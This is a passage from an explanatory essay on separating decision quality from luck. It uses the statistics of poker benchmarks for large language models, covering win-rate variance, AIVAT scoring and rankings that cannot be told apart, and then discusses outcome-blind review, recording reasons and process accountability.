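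First and second place were $3,050 apart, or about 4 bb/100. With a standard deviation of 80 bb/100, one player's standard error over 3,799 hands is about 13 bb/100, and the standard error of the difference between two players is about 18. The gap is therefore almost no evidence of which model was better, and a single pot could have reversed the order. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table*, an account of the event, describes a hand in which Gemini put 500 big blinds into the pot with queens against o3's aces. That is more than three times the final gap between o3 and Claude.

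TechRadar attributed o3's win to "playing the most consistent game". The results suggest that o3 could beat this group of opponents, because its win rate of 48 big blinds per 100 hands was about 3.7 standard errors above zero. But one opponent, Llama 4, was very weak and lost its entire $100,000, which is close to the $99,128 that the top three models won together.

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had each model play 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against the same strong program and scored the results with AIVAT. The table gives some of these results, with the standard deviation of each as the margin.

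| Player | Luck-adjusted win rate (bb/100) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 ± 4.5 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
| A program that folds whenever it can | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |

If results varied as much as in the Claudico match, the standard error over 5,000 hands would be about 18 bb/100 without the adjustment. With it, the test clearly shows that the best models lost to the program and that they played far better than GPT-4. But it can't rank the top few models. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were 1.8 bb/100 apart, well below the standard error of about 4.8 for that difference.

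Provost and colleagues point out that some mistakes lose very little against a near-equilibrium program, so the test is incomplete even with less luck. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always throws rock would score as well on average against random play as a perfect player. The models rarely varied their play as an equilibrium strategy requires, so an opponent who adapted to them could probably win more than the table suggests.

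Later models have done better on the same test. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored −13.2 ± 2.5 bb/100 with ordinary instructions, and −5.7 ± 2.1 bb/100 when a program sorted each situation and supplied advice written by expert players.

Other tests have the models play each other. In *Poker Arena* (2026), Claude won 15,730 chips over 50 sessions and Grok came second with 3,705. Claude's lead is only about 1.7 times its standard error, assuming Grok's results varied as much as Claude's. The four models in the middle were statistically tied. In *Game Arena* (2026), Grok 4 beat only three of its nine opponents, but it won so heavily against the weak ones that its average win rate was high. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) ranks 28 models at two-player hold'em. GPT-6 Astra came first, but its margin of error overlaps with those of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

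### Hiding the outcome from reviewers

Most human decisions have no known odds that could be used to correct the result for luck, but a reviewer can still judge them without knowing how they turned out. A poker player can describe a hand to a coach up to the moment of the decision, leaving out the opponent's cards and any cards dealt later. A hospital can give reviewers only the patient's notes from before the operation.

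Hiding the outcome should work better than asking people to disregard it. In Baron and Hershey's experiments, even students who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings to decisions that ended well. To hide the outcomes of operations in which the patient died, a hospital has to mix in some that succeeded. If it reviewed only the deaths, every reviewer would know the outcome without being told.

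Hiding the outcome also prevents the reviewer from learning from it, and there can be a lot to learn when the risk is uncertain. A reviewer can instead rate the decision twice, before and after learning the outcome. If the second rating is much lower, the reviewer has to explain what the outcome revealed about the risk.

In Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments with the flooded farm, estimating the risk first helped somewhat, but an expert's estimate helped more. Reviewers should therefore probably be given an expert's estimate when one exists.

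### Writing down the reasons

If people record their reasons when they make a decision, nobody can adjust those reasons afterwards to fit the result. Fixing AIVAT's baseline in advance serves the same purpose. For a poker hand, the record might include the cards the opponent was likely to hold, the estimated chance of winning and what would change the player's mind. Making the record beforehand made a large difference in Bui's tests of language models, though people may not benefit as much.

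Recorded reasons can also reveal mistakes that a win rate hides, since a bet based on misread cards can still win. PokerBattle.ai logged the models' reasoning for every decision. Van der Hoeven describes an analysis of these logs by the poker player Victoria Livschitz, who warned that 3,800 hands were too few for firm conclusions about results. The logs still showed that some models misstated their own cards and then justified aggressive bets with cards they didn't have. Many apparent bluffs came from such misreadings. Provost and colleagues found that even GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, for example by treating two cards of different suits as if they matched.

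People who write down their probabilities can check them as a group. Suppose an investor gives each of ten projects a 70% chance of success and only five succeed. If the estimates were right, five or fewer would succeed about 15% of the time, so the result is weak evidence against them. If only 50 of 100 such projects succeed, the shortfall is more than four standard errors, and the investor was clearly too confident.

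### Accountability for the process

An organisation can reward people for how they decide. Under *process accountability*, a manager has to show that they gathered the relevant facts, considered alternatives and estimated the odds, but doesn't lose a bonus if a sound project fails. This makes it safe to recommend a good but risky project, which a manager paid only for success might turn down.

However, the organisation must be able to see the reasoning behind a decision. If it sees only the paperwork, managers have a reason to produce good paperwork, and a careless decision with a long report may pass. Rewarding results is cruder, but it is harder for managers to earn those rewards with a report.

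A more serious problem arises when everyone follows the process but its assumptions are wrong. A process review replaces the result with the reviewer's own estimate, so any error in that estimate makes the score wrong too. AIVAT avoids this because it starts from the real result and removes only luck that averages zero. A losing strategy therefore still has a losing average, even with a bad baseline.

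The player with the kings could lose a lot this way. That player assumed that the opponent would stake 100 big blinds with aces, queens or jacks, each equally likely, which made the bet worth about +21 big blinds. If the opponent in fact does this only with aces, the bet loses 64 big blinds on average. After 20 such hands, the player's decisions would total about +430 when scored by the original assumption, while the expected real result is −1,280. If the assumption were right, a result that bad would be nearly four standard deviations below expectation.

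The player could spot the mistake even sooner from the opponent's cards. If aces, queens and jacks were equally likely, the chance of the opponent showing aces five times in a row would be only 1 in 243. A player who tried to avoid judging by outcomes by ignoring everything that happened after the bet would miss this evidence too.

The same applies to a hospital whose guidelines assume that an operation kills 8% of patients. Reviewers who check only whether surgeons followed the guidelines will approve every operation, even if the true rate is 40%. At a rate of 8%, four or more patients would die in a set of ten operations only about once in 170 sets. Each surgeon may have decided well given the guidelines, but the hospital should stop relying on the guidelines until it knows why so many patients died.
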